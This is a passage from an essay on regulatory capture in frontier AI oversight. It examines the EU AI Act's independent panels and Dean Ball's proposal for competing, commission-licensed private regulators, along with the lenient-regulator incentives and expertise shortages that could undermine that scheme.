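The EU's AI Act contains partial versions of some of these checks. Its scientific panel, made up of experts who must be independent of AI developers, can alert the AI Office to risks the office may have missed. The panel is somewhat like a research contrarian, but its job is to warn about models, not to criticise the office's own judgement, and the Commission selects its members. The Act also provides for an advisory forum that includes both civil society and industry, but the forum has neither the access to company files nor the power to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite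 wanted for public-interest groups.

The Commission's power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model is most similar to the Gujarat reform, because the developer does not choose the experts. But it applies only when the Commission decides to run its own evaluation, not to routine outside testing under the code.

The Act does not require the AI Office to have a devil's advocate or rotate its evaluators, and it sets aside no money for public-interest groups to oppose developers. The office could introduce the first two internally, so it may already have them even though the law does not require them. California's SB 53 creates no independent panel or funded advocate to challenge how officials read developers' reports.

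### Competing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a way to avoid relying on a central agency. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, which would audit it every year. In return, the developer could not be sued for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

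The proposal rests partly on the risk of capture. Like Kwak, Ball thinks that capture often arises without corruption, "almost sociologically". He worries at least as much that people in other industries, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could lobby one powerful agency to hold back AI that competes with them. Several private bodies with narrow remits would give these groups no single target, and competition between the bodies would encourage new methods, such as using AI to monitor AI.

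But firms can capture private regulators too, perhaps more easily than public ones. Letting a developer choose its regulator would give that regulator the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Kwak adds that the Office of Thrift Supervision, a public agency that depended on fees from the lenders it supervised, appeared to attract them by promising lax regulation.

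Ball anticipates this race to the bottom. If a private regulator ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits, so careful developers should avoid a lax regulator. But if, for example, a lenient regulator saves a developer $50 million a year and losing protection would cost it $1 billion, the developer will choose the lenient regulator unless it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 5%. The commission might also hesitate to punish three leading developers for a failure that involved only one. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct, which leaves milder leniency largely unpunished.

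He also concedes that private regulators would need to hire from the AI industry. He suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, barring people who recently worked for a developer from the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Selling shares would remove a financial interest, but only the cap would do much to limit how far staff share the industry's outlook, and it would also leave the regulators with less expertise.

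The shortage of experts is a problem for the whole design. Economists have argued that dividing oversight among several regulators makes it harder for a firm to collude with them, because none of them controls all the information. But Moss and Carpenter point out that in very complex industries, dividing oversight may reduce each regulator's capacity and make it more dependent on insiders. Splitting the AI Office's 36 evaluators among four bodies would leave nine in each. Private bodies could pay more and might attract new people, though they would often be bidding against each other. The commission would have to judge their work and could come to depend on them, much as an agency depends on the firms it regulates.

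The commission could remove the scheme's worst incentive and keep some of its advantages. It could license several private regulators with different methods, but assign them to developers itself, pay them from a common fund and have a rival repeat their tests. It could also give more work to those whose findings held up, so that they would still compete, but for its approval instead of the developers'.
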